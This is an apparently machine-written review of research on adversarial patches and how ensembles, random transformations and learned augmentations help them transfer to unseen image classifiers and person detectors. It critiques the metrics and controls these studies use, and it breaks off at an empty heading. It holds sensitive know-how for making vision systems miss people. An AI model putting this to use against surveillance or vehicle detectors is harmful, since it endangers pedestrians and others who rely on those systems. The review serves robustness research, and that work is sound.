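# How ensembles, meta-learning and data augmentation help adversarial patches transfer to unseen models

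## What a universal patch is and how its transfer is measured

An adversarial patch is a region of an image whose pixels an attacker has computed to make a computer-vision model err on nearly any picture that contains it. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker or paste it in digitally. It may cause an image classifier to label a photograph of a banana as a toaster, or a person detector to miss the person holding the patch. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) presented the design that most later work has kept. Earlier attacks mostly altered every pixel of one picture by amounts too small for a person to notice. Brown and colleagues instead replaced part of the picture with a visible patch and required the same patch to work on every picture. A patch that does so is called universal.

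To compute a patch, an attacker needs a model whose weights they can read. The target system usually runs a different model, on which the patch tends to be less effective. Researchers have tried to reduce this loss by training one patch against several models at once (an ensemble), by learning a starting patch that adapts quickly to a new model (meta-learning), and by randomly altering the pictures, the model or the patch during training (data augmentation and related methods). The scores used to measure how much each method helps are harder to compare than the papers' tables suggest.

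### Training as a search over pixels

Engineers who train a network hold the pictures fixed and adjust the weights. Patch training turns this round. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, froze every weight in a person detector and let the optimiser change only the pixels of the patch, which started out as random values. For a classifier, Brown and colleagues wrote the goal as

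$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $l$ a location in it, $t$ a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size, and $\hat y$ the class the attacker wants the classifier to output. $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the picture with the transformed patch $p$ pasted in at $l$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random pictures, locations and transformations. Averaging makes the patch universal, because a pattern that works against only one background gets a low average.

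An attack on a detector usually lowers the confidence with which the detector reports a person. Thys and colleagues ran the detector on unaltered pictures to find the people, pasted the current patch onto each person, ran the detector again, and computed a loss from the remaining confidence. They backpropagated that loss through the frozen network to the patch's pixels. Because the detector itself locates the people, the procedure needs no human labels and can use any footage.

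Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, a method that trains against a single detector and randomly varies it, wrote the detector version in a form that makes the transfer problem easy to see. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\hat\tau = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, f, \tau) + \lambda J(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the patch, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the training pictures, $f$ is the detector, $L$ is a loss that falls as detection fails, and $J$ is a penalty on rough, noisy patterns with weight $\lambda$. The detector $f$ stands next to the picture $x_i$ as one more fixed input.

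### New images and new models

A network trained on too few pictures fits their quirks and does badly on new ones. A patch can likewise overfit its training pictures, and it can also overfit the one detector it was trained on. Huang and colleagues borrowed a standard bound from learning theory, in which the gap between training and test performance shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log c / N}$, where $c$ measures the complexity of what is being learned and $N$ is the number of samples. For a patch, each sample is a pair of a picture and a model, so more pictures, more models or a simpler patch should all help. The bound is a useful analogy but not much of a proof, because it assumes independent draws from one distribution, and the few detectors that research groups have released don't come close to meeting that assumption.

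A surrogate is a model whose weights the attacker has and trains the patch against. A held-out model is used only to test the patch. The patch's effect on its surrogates is the white-box result, and its effect on held-out models is the black-box result. Some authors use "black-box" more loosely. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also uses it for attackers who submit images to the target model and study its outputs, which transfer does not allow.

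Most of the person-detection results use the INRIA person dataset, which has 614 training pictures and 288 test pictures. Thys and colleagues chose it because it shows full-body pedestrians, much as a surveillance camera would. COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs, labels even a lone hand as a person, so there is no consistent place to put a patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still reports results on INRIA, as well as COCO, with seven detectors.

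Huang and colleagues measured how much a patch weakens when the detector, the dataset or both change. They used the Thys method, which later papers call AdvPatch, to train a patch against the detector YOLOv5 on the INRIA training pictures. On their scale, 100 means that detection is unchanged and lower scores mean a stronger patch. On INRIA test pictures, YOLOv5 scored 13.39 and seven held-out detectors averaged 48.25. YOLOv5 scored 45.83 on COCO pictures, so changing the dataset weakened this patch nearly as much as changing the model. With both changes, the score was 52.54. Huang and colleagues list no plain-coloured patch for the COCO pictures, so some of YOLOv5's recovery there may come from how much of each person the patch covers.

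### Classifiers and two kinds of detector

A classifier outputs one list of class probabilities for the whole picture, so only one label can rank first. Brown and colleagues thought their patch exploited this by being conspicuous enough to outweigh everything else in the picture.

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, selected from a much larger set of candidates. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family and SSD, compute boxes and classes in a single pass over the image. YOLOv2 divides the image into cells 32 pixels wide and makes five predictions per cell, so an image 416 pixels square yields 845 candidates. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first run a network that proposes regions likely to hold an object and then classify the contents of each region. Many candidates overlap the same person, so non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident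 one and discards the others that overlap it.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that if a patch suppresses only the best candidate, the clean-up step promotes another. An attacker therefore has to make every candidate that overlaps the person fail together. The number and layout of candidates differ between detector designs, so Faster R-CNN is a serious test for a patch trained on YOLO. Thys and colleagues reported that their YOLOv2 patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and suggested training against several architectures at once.

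### Success rate and average precision

For classifiers, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test pictures on which the patch produces the intended error. Brown and colleagues computed each rate from 400 random test pictures, with the patch at a random place in each. For detectors, attack success rate usually means the share of people the detector finds without the patch but misses with it.

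Average precision (AP) combines a detector's precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true boxes that a correct prediction matches. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Lowering the confidence cut-off raises recall and tends to lower precision. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes, so it equals AP when "person" is the only class.

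A low AP does not prove that a patch has hidden anyone. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, showed pictures attacked with a T-SEA patch in which mAP fell almost to zero although the detector still marked every person. In some, the patch had broken one box into several fragments, none of which met the 0.5 threshold for a match. In others, a single box remained but covered only part of the body. A car would still brake for people detected in either way. The attack success rate has the same weakness because it uses the same matching rule. Cao and colleagues proposed a stricter version that counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. However, it counts a picture as a success if even one person in it is hidden, which makes it rather generous on crowded scenes. Most transfer studies report AP, so their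 figures are safer to read as damage to detection than as people made invisible.

Scores from different papers also aren't directly comparable, mainly because the papers use different ground truth. Thys and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) all treat the detector's own output on the unpatched pictures as the true boxes, so the clean score is perfect by construction. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reweights its surrogates during training, uses the dataset's labels instead, so YOLOv2 scores 80.68 without a patch. The table compares the AdvPatch scores from *T-SEA* and *DOEPatch*, both measured on the INRIA test pictures with YOLOv2 as the surrogate.

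| Detector | Truth: own clean boxes (clean / noise patch / AdvPatch) | Truth: dataset labels (clean / noise patch / AdvPatch) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 100 / 70.67 / 5.66 | 80.68 / 76.85 / 12.59 |
| YOLOv3 (held-out) | 100 / 75.80 / 40.26 | 87.00 / 85.95 / 70.08 |
| YOLOv4 (held-out) | 100 / 75.10 / 48.49 | 94.60 / 91.67 / 65.46 |

On YOLOv3, the same attack lowers AP by about 60 points in one paper and 17 in the other. The difference in ground truth cannot fully explain this gap, because a patch of plain random noise lowers AP by 24 points in the first paper and about 1 in the second. The size of the patch relative to the person and the confidence below which predictions are discarded probably matter too, and each group chooses its own values. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) differs even more. It scores against labelled boxes and averages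 AP over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and its test procedure pastes the patch only half the time, at half the length of the box's shorter side. An AP of 40 under those rules is barely comparable to an AP of 40 in *T-SEA*. Comparisons within one paper's table are usually sound, but across papers it is better to compare how much more each patch lowers AP than a control patch does.

All of these scores come from pasting patches flat into stored pictures. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared this method with photographs of real patches in seven scenes. The success rates agreed fairly well overall (93.54% consistency), but for close views from a steep angle, flat pasting could predict high success where the physical patch almost never worked. Digital scores are good enough for ranking training techniques, but not for predicting how well a physical patch works at such angles.

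### Control patches

A patch hides part of the object, which lowers detection accuracy whatever the patch's pattern. Researchers measure this effect with a control patch of the same size, filled with grey, white or random noise. In tests by Huang and colleagues, mAP with a plain grey patch was 81.86 on YOLOv5 and only 61.75 on Faster R-CNN, although the patch had no adversarial pattern.

In their results, an AdvPatch trained on YOLOv2 lowers the held-out Faster R-CNN's score from 100 to 39.27, and a T-SEA patch lowers it to 16.38. Grey alone lowers it to 61.75, so the adversarial pattern accounts for 22.48 points of AdvPatch's reduction and 45.37 points of T-SEA's, or twice as much. Comparing the full reductions from the clean score, 60.73 and 83.62 points, makes T-SEA look only about a third stronger.

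Subtracting the effect of the grey patch can reverse a ranking. AdvPatch leaves Faster R-CNN with a slightly lower raw score (39.27) than YOLOv5 (43.38), which suggests that it transfers better to Faster R-CNN. But the grey patch lowers YOLOv5's score far less, so the pattern itself accounts for a drop of 38.48 points on YOLOv5 and only 22.48 on Faster R-CNN.

The subtraction is approximate because the effects of covering the object and of the pattern may not simply add, and because scores cannot fall below zero, which limits the measurable drop for very strong patches. The result also depends on the control. Scores for grey, white and noise patches are within about 3.5 points of each other in Huang and colleagues' table, but on one of the Faster R-CNN variants that Wu and colleagues attacked, noise lowered AP from 82.2 to 59.8 and grey lowered it to 50.0. Wu and colleagues also tried a crop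 from a Georges Seurat painting that looked much like their best patch. It did not consistently lower AP more than plain grey, which suggests that the exact pixels matter more than the general look.

Classifier studies also need controls. Brown and colleagues tested a photograph of a real toaster to check that their toaster patch did more than show the classifier a toaster, and the photograph was less effective. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for classifiers, compares its adversarial patches with random ones.

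### The two costs of transfer

Methods that improve transfer charge for it in computation and in strength on the surrogates.

Computation is easiest to count in surrogate passes, each of which is one forward and one backward computation through one surrogate for one batch of pictures. Huang and colleagues trained on the 614 INRIA pictures in batches of eight for up to 1,000 rounds, which comes to about 77 passes a round and up to about 77,000 in all. The same schedule against three detectors would take up to about 231,000. Passes are an imperfect measure because a pass through a large two-stage detector takes more computation than one through a tiny YOLO, batch sizes differ, and the count leaves out the extra forward run that locates the people. But papers report running times so unevenly that passes are often the only figure a reader can work out. Tan and colleagues limited their ensembles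 to two or three detectors because their laboratory lacked the computing power for more. Huang and colleagues add that several suitable models for the same task can be hard to find.

The other drawback is a weaker attack on the surrogate, because a patch has a limited number of pixels and the pattern that works best across three models is seldom the best for any one of them. If a technique lowers the average AP on held-out detectors from 50 to 40 but raises it on the surrogate from 5 to 15, an attacker who targets only unseen detectors benefits. An engineer testing a detector whose weights are available should use the patch made without the technique, because the other would make the detector look more robust than it is.

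## Random transformations during training, from 2017

Researchers first used random transformations in attack training to make adversarial images work through a camera, and only later to help them transfer. An image that fooled a classifier as a stored file often stopped fooling it after a small rotation or a change in lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this by applying such changes at random while computing the attack, a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). A year later, another group used random resizing to make attacks work on models they had not trained against. The similarity between the two procedures raises the question of whether a patch trained to work through a camera also transfers better.

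### Averaging over viewing conditions

An ordinary targeted attack turns a picture $x$ into a similar picture $x'$ that maximises $\log P(y_t \mid x')$, where $P(y_t \mid x')$ is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen class $y_t$. Athalye and colleagues maximised an average instead:

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

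$T$ is the attacker's chosen distribution of transformations, from which $t$ is drawn. The distance $d$ compares the altered and original pictures after the transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for visible changes. Brown and colleagues' patch objective keeps the first term, also averages over many pictures and patch locations, and drops the penalty because a patch doesn't have to be inconspicuous.

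A small invented example shows what the average changes. The table gives the probability of the target class for two patches at five angles.

| | −20° | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° | Mean probability | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, trained at 0° only | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.24 | −2.50 |
| Patch B, trained at all five angles | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.45 |

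At 0°, patch A has a better log probability than patch B (−0.05 against −0.36), so training on upright patches alone would produce A. But B has a much better average over the five angles. A class with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first, so B succeeds at every angle and A at only one.

Nobody can exactly compute the average over a continuous range of angles, sizes and lighting, so Athalye and colleagues estimated it. At each step they drew a new random sample of transformations, averaged over the sample, and backpropagated through the transformations to the pixels. One draw per step would work in principle, because the errors tend to cancel over many steps, but each step would be noisy. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws and about four times the computation.

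For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 rendered views per step. Each new pose took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next. This reduced only the rendering work, because the object's texture changed at each step and all 40 views still had to go through the classifier.

Patch training does much of this averaging without extra passes through the surrogate, because each picture in a batch can carry the patch at its own random angle, size and place. A batch of eight pictures therefore gives eight random draws. Extra passes are necessary only if the attacker wants several versions of the same picture in one step.

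Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. For flat pictures, they used rotations of up to 22.5° either way, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and slight changes in brightness. They tested 1,000 pictures under 1,000 random transformations each, and the classifier output the target class 96.4% of the time. For simulated three-dimensional objects, it did so 83.4% of the time, with wide variation between objects. They also printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59.

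Athalye and colleagues found that an example needs a larger change to the picture to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together than to survive rotation alone. A patch has no limit on how much its pixels may change, but its area is fixed, so a patch trained for too many conditions will probably be weaker in each of them. The EOT results above are also all white-box, because Athalye and colleagues trained and tested on the same network and did not try a held-out one.

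### Random resizing to reach other models

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addressed the tendency of older, whole-picture attacks to transfer less well when optimised for longer. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. A change computed on Inception-v3 in a single step fooled that network on 64.6% of pictures and the held-out Inception-v4 on 23.5%. Computing the change in many small steps raised the success rate on Inception-v3 to 99.9% but lowered it on Inception-v4 to 14.8%, because the longer optimisation had fitted the change to Inception-v3's particular weights.

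Engineers who train networks reduce overfitting by randomly altering the training pictures, and Xie and colleagues did the same to the picture under attack. At each step, with probability $p$, they resized the 299-pixel picture to a random size below 330 pixels and padded it with zeros at random to 330. Otherwise they left it alone:

$$T(x;p) = \begin{cases} \text{pad}(\text{resize}(x)) & \text{with probability } p \\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

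Each step still uses one version of the picture, so the number of surrogate passes stays the same. The padded picture has about 22% more pixels, so each pass takes slightly more computation.

With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate and $p = 0.5$, the success rate on Inception-v3 rose from 20.8% to 53.8%, while the rate on ResNet-152 itself barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The rate rose less, from 4.6% to 11.1%, on a version of Inception-v3 defended by adversarial training, which means that its developers had trained it on attacked pictures to make it harder to fool.

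The drawback appeared when Xie and colleagues attacked several surrogates together. They computed the perturbation on six of seven networks, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this with each network held out in turn. The table averages the success rates over the seven runs. With momentum, each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, which also helps transfer.

| Attack | White-box, $p=0$ | White-box, $p=0.5$ | Black-box, $p=0$ | Black-box, $p=0.5$ |
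|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 96.7 | 90.9 | 25.1 | 50.8 |
| With momentum | 96.8 | 92.1 | 46.0 | 63.1 |

Without momentum, random resizing lowers white-box success by about 6 points and raises black-box success by about 26. With momentum, the changes are 5 and 17 points, so part of the gain from input diversity overlaps with the gain from momentum. As Xie and colleagues raised $p$ from 0 to 1, black-box success kept rising and white-box success kept falling. Small values of $p$ already gave a large part of the black-box gain with little loss of white-box success. At $p=1$ the attack never trains on the unaltered picture. They suggested $p=1$ against a network unlike any of the surrogates, and a moderate value when the target might be a network the attacker already has.

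Xie and colleagues tested on the top three defence entries and three official baseline models from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences. Their best-known result is an average success rate of 73.0% for input diversity with momentum, against 66.4% for the attack that won the competition. All three baseline models were among the eight surrogates, however, so only the defence entries test transfer to unseen models. On those, the averages work out at 51.4% for input diversity with momentum and 35.7% for the winning attack. Input diversity therefore improved transfer more than the headline figures suggest, but it succeeded on only about half the pictures.

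### Whether surviving a camera also helps transfer

Xie and colleagues named three differences between their method and EOT: they aimed at black-box attacks, they wanted to reduce overfitting, and they did not average over several transformations in a step. The last difference is fairly small, since one random draw gives a noisy estimate of that average. It matters somewhat in their setting because their attack takes fewer than 20 steps, which gives the noise little time to cancel, while patch training runs for tens of thousands of steps. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write the general attack with an average over transformations, the same form as EOT without its visibility penalty.

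The methods differ more clearly in how they chose their transformations. Athalye and colleagues chose theirs to imitate printing and photography. Xie and colleagues chose theirs by how well the attacks transferred, and found that resizing with padding worked better than rotation or flipping. Rotation is important when an object will be photographed, so a set of transformations designed to imitate viewing conditions may include many that do little to improve transfer to other models.

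The competition results also suggest that training through a transformation helps most when the target applies a similar one. Input diversity raised the attack's success from 45.7% to 69.8% against a defence that randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it, as the attack had done in training. Against the winning defence, which removed perturbations with a separate denoising network, it raised success only from 14.9% to 20.0%. The two defences differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

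EOT probably gives some transfer as a side effect, because a pattern that depends on one exact alignment of pixels will fail under rotation and also tend to fail on another network. Brown and colleagues' patch succeeded on other models, but their objective included random transformations from the start, so it is hard to tell from this early work how much the transformations contributed.

### A transformed picture as an extra model

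Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, gave the usual justification for transforming pictures during training. They called a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ loss-preserving if the classifier's loss on $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is about the same as on $x$ for any picture $x$. Transforming a picture and then classifying it is a single function, $f'(x) = f(\mathcal{T}(x))$. If $\mathcal{T}$ preserves the loss, $f'$ is about as good a classifier as $f$, and an attacker can train against both as if they were two models. Lin and colleagues called this model augmentation, and Gu and colleagues repeat the argument in their survey. The method is attractive because attackers often struggle to find enough suitable surrogates.

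Lin and colleagues' own transformation divides all the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which darkens the picture without changing its size, and the attack averages the gradients of the five copies at each step. They measured the loss of four networks on 1,000 pictures and found it stable for multipliers from 0.1 to 1.3. The darkest copy uses a multiplier of 0.0625, which is below anything they tested, so they did not confirm their claim that all five copies preserve the loss. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, average success on six held-out networks still rose from 29.5% to 49.3%, and white-box success stayed at 100%. The attack with copies used five times as many surrogate passes, and Lin and colleagues did not give the plain attack the same number.

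Athalye and colleagues also multiplied brightness by values between 0.5 and 2.0 as one way to imitate lighting. This somewhat supports the hope that EOT helps transfer, though Lin and colleagues' darker copies go well beyond ordinary lighting changes.

Shifting the picture offers a cheaper route. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that defended classifiers rely on different regions of a picture from ordinary ones, and wanted perturbations that depend less on exact position. They set out to maximise a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies:

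$$\arg\max_{x'} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x'), y)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the picture by $i$ and $j$ pixels, $J$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$, and $w_{ij}$ is smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to seven pixels each way give 225 copies. Dong and colleagues avoided computing a gradient for each by assuming that a network's gradient barely changes when the picture moves a few pixels. They computed one gradient, shifted it 225 ways and averaged the results, which amounts to blurring the gradient with a fixed filter. With four surrogates, adding this blur to input diversity with momentum raised average success on eight defended classifiers from about 62% to 82%.

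The shortcut also exposes a weakness in the extra-model argument. If every shifted copy has the same gradient, only shifted, the 225 supposed models contain no information that one model lacks, and the benefit must come from the blurring. A transformation that does nothing preserves the loss but adds no model. Preserving the loss keeps a transformed picture worth attacking, but the transformation helps only if it also changes the gradient in a way that other networks share.

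Lin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between copies and real models. The table gives the average success of four attacks on three adversarially trained networks. All four attacks already use input diversity and the blurred gradient.

| Surrogates | Darkened copies | Surrogate passes per step | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | none | 1 | 40.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 5 | 5 | 68.5 |
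| Four networks | none | 4 | 79.6 |
| Four networks | 5 | 20 | 93.5 |

Attacking four real networks worked better than attacking five copies of one network and needed fewer passes. Combining the two methods worked best, at 20 passes a step. The comparison isn't clean, because the attacks with copies also used a different form of momentum, and the three targets were adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, which were both among the four surrogates. Even so, copies seem useful in addition to real surrogates but poor as a replacement for them, at least when an attacker can get both.

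The learning-theory bound that Huang and colleagues applied to patches leads to the same expectation. Copies nominally add picture-model pairs, but they all share one set of weights and are far from independent.

### Block-wise and learned transformations

Later researchers mostly tried to make the copies more different from each other. In *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) argued that earlier methods changed the whole picture uniformly, which gave too little variety. They split the picture into a three by three grid and applied a random transformation to each block, such as a change of brightness or a half turn. The blocks stay in place, so the parts of an object keep their relative positions. Each step averages the gradients of 20 such copies. White-box success stayed at or near 100%, and the method beat five earlier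 transformation attacks on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small tiles.

Wang and colleagues supported their argument with a correlation. They measured how far each earlier method's transformed pictures were from the originals, using a standard score of perceptual difference, and compared this with how well the method transferred from ResNet-18 to Inception-v3. Shifting scored about 0.25 and transferred on 57.4% of pictures. Darkened copies scored 0.48 and transferred on 79.3%. Admix, which blends in parts of pictures from other classes, scored 0.73 and transferred on 83.6%. But shifting with the blurred gradient needs only one picture per step, while darkened copies need five and Admix needs 15. Variety and computation therefore rise together, and the comparison cannot show which of them produces the transfer.

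Other groups let an algorithm choose the transformations. Gu and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which a small network learns to alter pictures so that the attack stops working, while the attack learns to survive the alterations. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses no separate network. Its method keeps a list of candidate operations with a probability for each, samples several combinations at every step, and raises the probability of the operations that most increase the surrogate's loss. The method was motivated by a small experiment with five operations, in which the best choice differed between pictures and between steps. Shuffling parts of the picture worked best on one picture when the attack had a single step. With two steps, cropping followed by scaling fooled six of nine held-out models, and shuffling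 was no longer the best first operation. Adding more operations could also weaken the attack, because some combinations destroy the information in the picture. Zhu and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier transformation attacks on ImageNet.

These methods use different numbers of transformed pictures per step, so a ranking in one paper may reflect the amount of computation as much as the ideas. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore gave every method 21 transformed pictures per step in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Their own method stretches and shrinks strips of the picture, then tilts the whole picture in perspective. They chose these operations because they think copies that look different to a person can still produce nearly the same output in a network's first layers, which makes their gradients redundant.

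With the budget equal, Liu and colleagues' method had the highest success in 31 of the 51 pairings of a surrogate with a held-out model. When they picked the best surrogate for each target separately, it won on six of 11 targets, a real but not overwhelming lead. Most methods improved as the number of pictures per step rose from 10 to 101, though some gained little once the additional pictures became redundant. Budget alone can therefore move a method up a ranking. Liu and colleagues ran the comparison to support their own method, took most of the competing methods unchanged from a public library, and used one random seed unless they stated otherwise. A comparison by a group without its own method in the table would be more convincing.

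### How much of this applies to patches

Apart from EOT, the experiments above attack image classifiers with faint perturbations spread over the whole image, limited to 15 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, so it is risky to apply their numbers to patches. None of the experiments trains a patch with and without the transformations and tests both on held-out models.

A faint perturbation is usually made for one picture, often with a single surrogate, so almost any added variety reduces overfitting. A universal patch is already trained on hundreds of pictures, normally with random placement and scaling of the patch, so patch training almost never has an equivalent of $p = 0$. Random resizing of the whole picture may therefore add less than the 26 points that Xie and colleagues measured. Unlike moving the patch, though, it would also change how the background falls on the network's grid.

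Patch training also takes tens of thousands of steps, whereas attacks on single pictures typically take 10 to 20. With so few steps, averaging over 20 transformed copies in each one greatly improves the gradient. In patch training, single random draws average out over the steps. Using 20 copies per step would raise Huang and colleagues' roughly 77,000 surrogate passes to more than 1.5 million, and an attacker could probably make better use of that computation by adding surrogates.

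A 2020 method described by Gu and colleagues comes closer to the universal case. It passes the gradient through a learned normalisation layer, so that neighbouring pixels change in similar ways. When its developers trained the layer on many pictures, the perturbations converged to a single pattern that worked on many inputs, although the training did not aim for universality. The pattern was still faint and covered the whole picture. The augmentation test that Huang and colleagues included in *T-SEA* gives more direct evidence for visible patches on detectors.

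## One patch trained on several classifiers, from 2017

Transformed copies of a network all share its weights, but an attacker with access to several networks can train against all of them at once. Researchers tested this on whole-image attacks a year before Brown and colleagues presented the universal patch. The earlier results for targeted errors, in which the classifier must output a label the attacker chose, explain much of how patches later performed.

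### Why a chosen label rarely transferred

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used five ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They took 100 pictures that all five classified correctly and, for each, picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one.

Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, transferred well. An attack computed on one network cut the accuracy of the others from 100% to between 5% and 39%. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label on every picture for the network they were computed on, but on only 0% to 4% of pictures for any other network. Larger pixel changes did not help targeted attacks transfer.

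Liu and colleagues used the geometry of the networks to explain why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. The loss gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, so the best small change for one network would barely help against another. They also moved a picture of an anemone fish step by step along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped the label that each network gave at each point of that plane. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline for all five networks. A change big enough to leave that region on one network therefore tends to leave it on the others, which is all an untargeted attack needs. Further out, the networks disagreed about the label, even the three ResNets, and none of them gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the plane. A targeted attack has to reach the region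 of one particular label, which is small and not in the same place for every network. The maps cover a single picture, so they illustrate this explanation but are only weak evidence for it.

Their remedy was to look for a change that works on several networks together. For $k$ surrogates, they maximised

$$\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, P_i(y^{*} \mid x')$$

where $P_i(y^{*} \mid x')$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the target label and the weights $\alpha_i$ are equal and add up to 1. They trained on four of the networks, tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each network in turn. The table gives the percentage of pictures that received the target label.

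| Held-out network | Best single surrogate | Ensemble of the other four | The same ensemble on its own four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 38 | 80 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 43 | 79 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 46 | 85 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 24 | 71 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 11 | 90 |

The gain is large, but the ensemble attack also changed the pixels more, with a root mean square change of about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale against 23 for the single-network attack. Most of the gain probably still comes from the ensemble, since larger changes had not helped the single-network attack. The ensemble attack needs four surrogate passes per step instead of one, and success on the surrogates fell from 100% to an average of 81%.

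Part of that loss may come from the formula, which, as Liu and colleagues noted, doesn't force any individual surrogate to output the target label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four surrogates give one image target probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and give another 0.6 each. The logarithm of the average probability is −0.39 for the first image and −0.51 for the second, so the formula scores the first higher even though it fails on one network. A loss ensemble averages the four logarithms instead, which gives −1.23 and −0.51, so the image that works on all four networks scores higher. In practice, Liu and colleagues computed a separate update for each network and added the four, which may have softened the effect.

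Liu and colleagues also submitted 100 targeted images made with VGG-16 alone and 100 made with an ensemble to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose models they knew nothing about. Clarifai returned labels close to the target for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. Its labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge by eye which ones were close.

### Brown and colleagues' comparison

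All of these attacks were computed for one picture at a time. Brown and colleagues wanted a chosen label on any picture, which is harder, but they let the attack completely replace part of the picture. Their placement operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ includes a mask that lets the patch have any shape. The pasting is differentiable, so the gradient of the target label's log probability can be backpropagated to the patch's pixels.

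They trained patches for the label "toaster" on five ImageNet classifiers (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and compared four cases:

- a patch trained and tested on a single network
- a patch trained on all five networks and scored by its average success on the same five
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth
- a photograph of a real toaster, as the control

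Brown and colleagues plotted the success rate against the share of the picture the patch covered, but published no table of the rates. In the plot, the white-box patches were already very successful when they covered 10% of the picture, and the toaster photograph did much worse.

A patch's loss of strength on a held-out model can be expressed as the extra area it needs to make up the difference. If a patch covering 10% of the picture reaches some success rate on its surrogates, this measure is how much more of the picture a patch must cover to reach the same rate on a network it was not trained on. Brown and colleagues gave no figure for this. They wrote that their black-box patches needed to be significantly larger than earlier attacks, but their example of an earlier attack altered one pixel of a tiny picture, in the white-box setting, and counted any wrong label as success. That comparison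 changes too many things to isolate the effect of transfer on patch size.

In the best-known demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When they placed the printed patch next to the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. This is a white-box result, because VGG16 was one of the five networks they trained the patch on. They also tried the patch on Demitasse, a phone app they had not trained against. It transferred to some extent, but only when it filled a significant part of the view, more than in the banana photograph. They had not optimised the patch for printing, so some of that extra area may have made up for the effects of the printer and camera rather than for the change of model.

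Brown and colleagues also made disguised versions of the patch, which had to stay close to a tie-dye pattern inside a peace sign. These kept much of their effectiveness, but mainly at larger sizes.

### Leave-one-out testing

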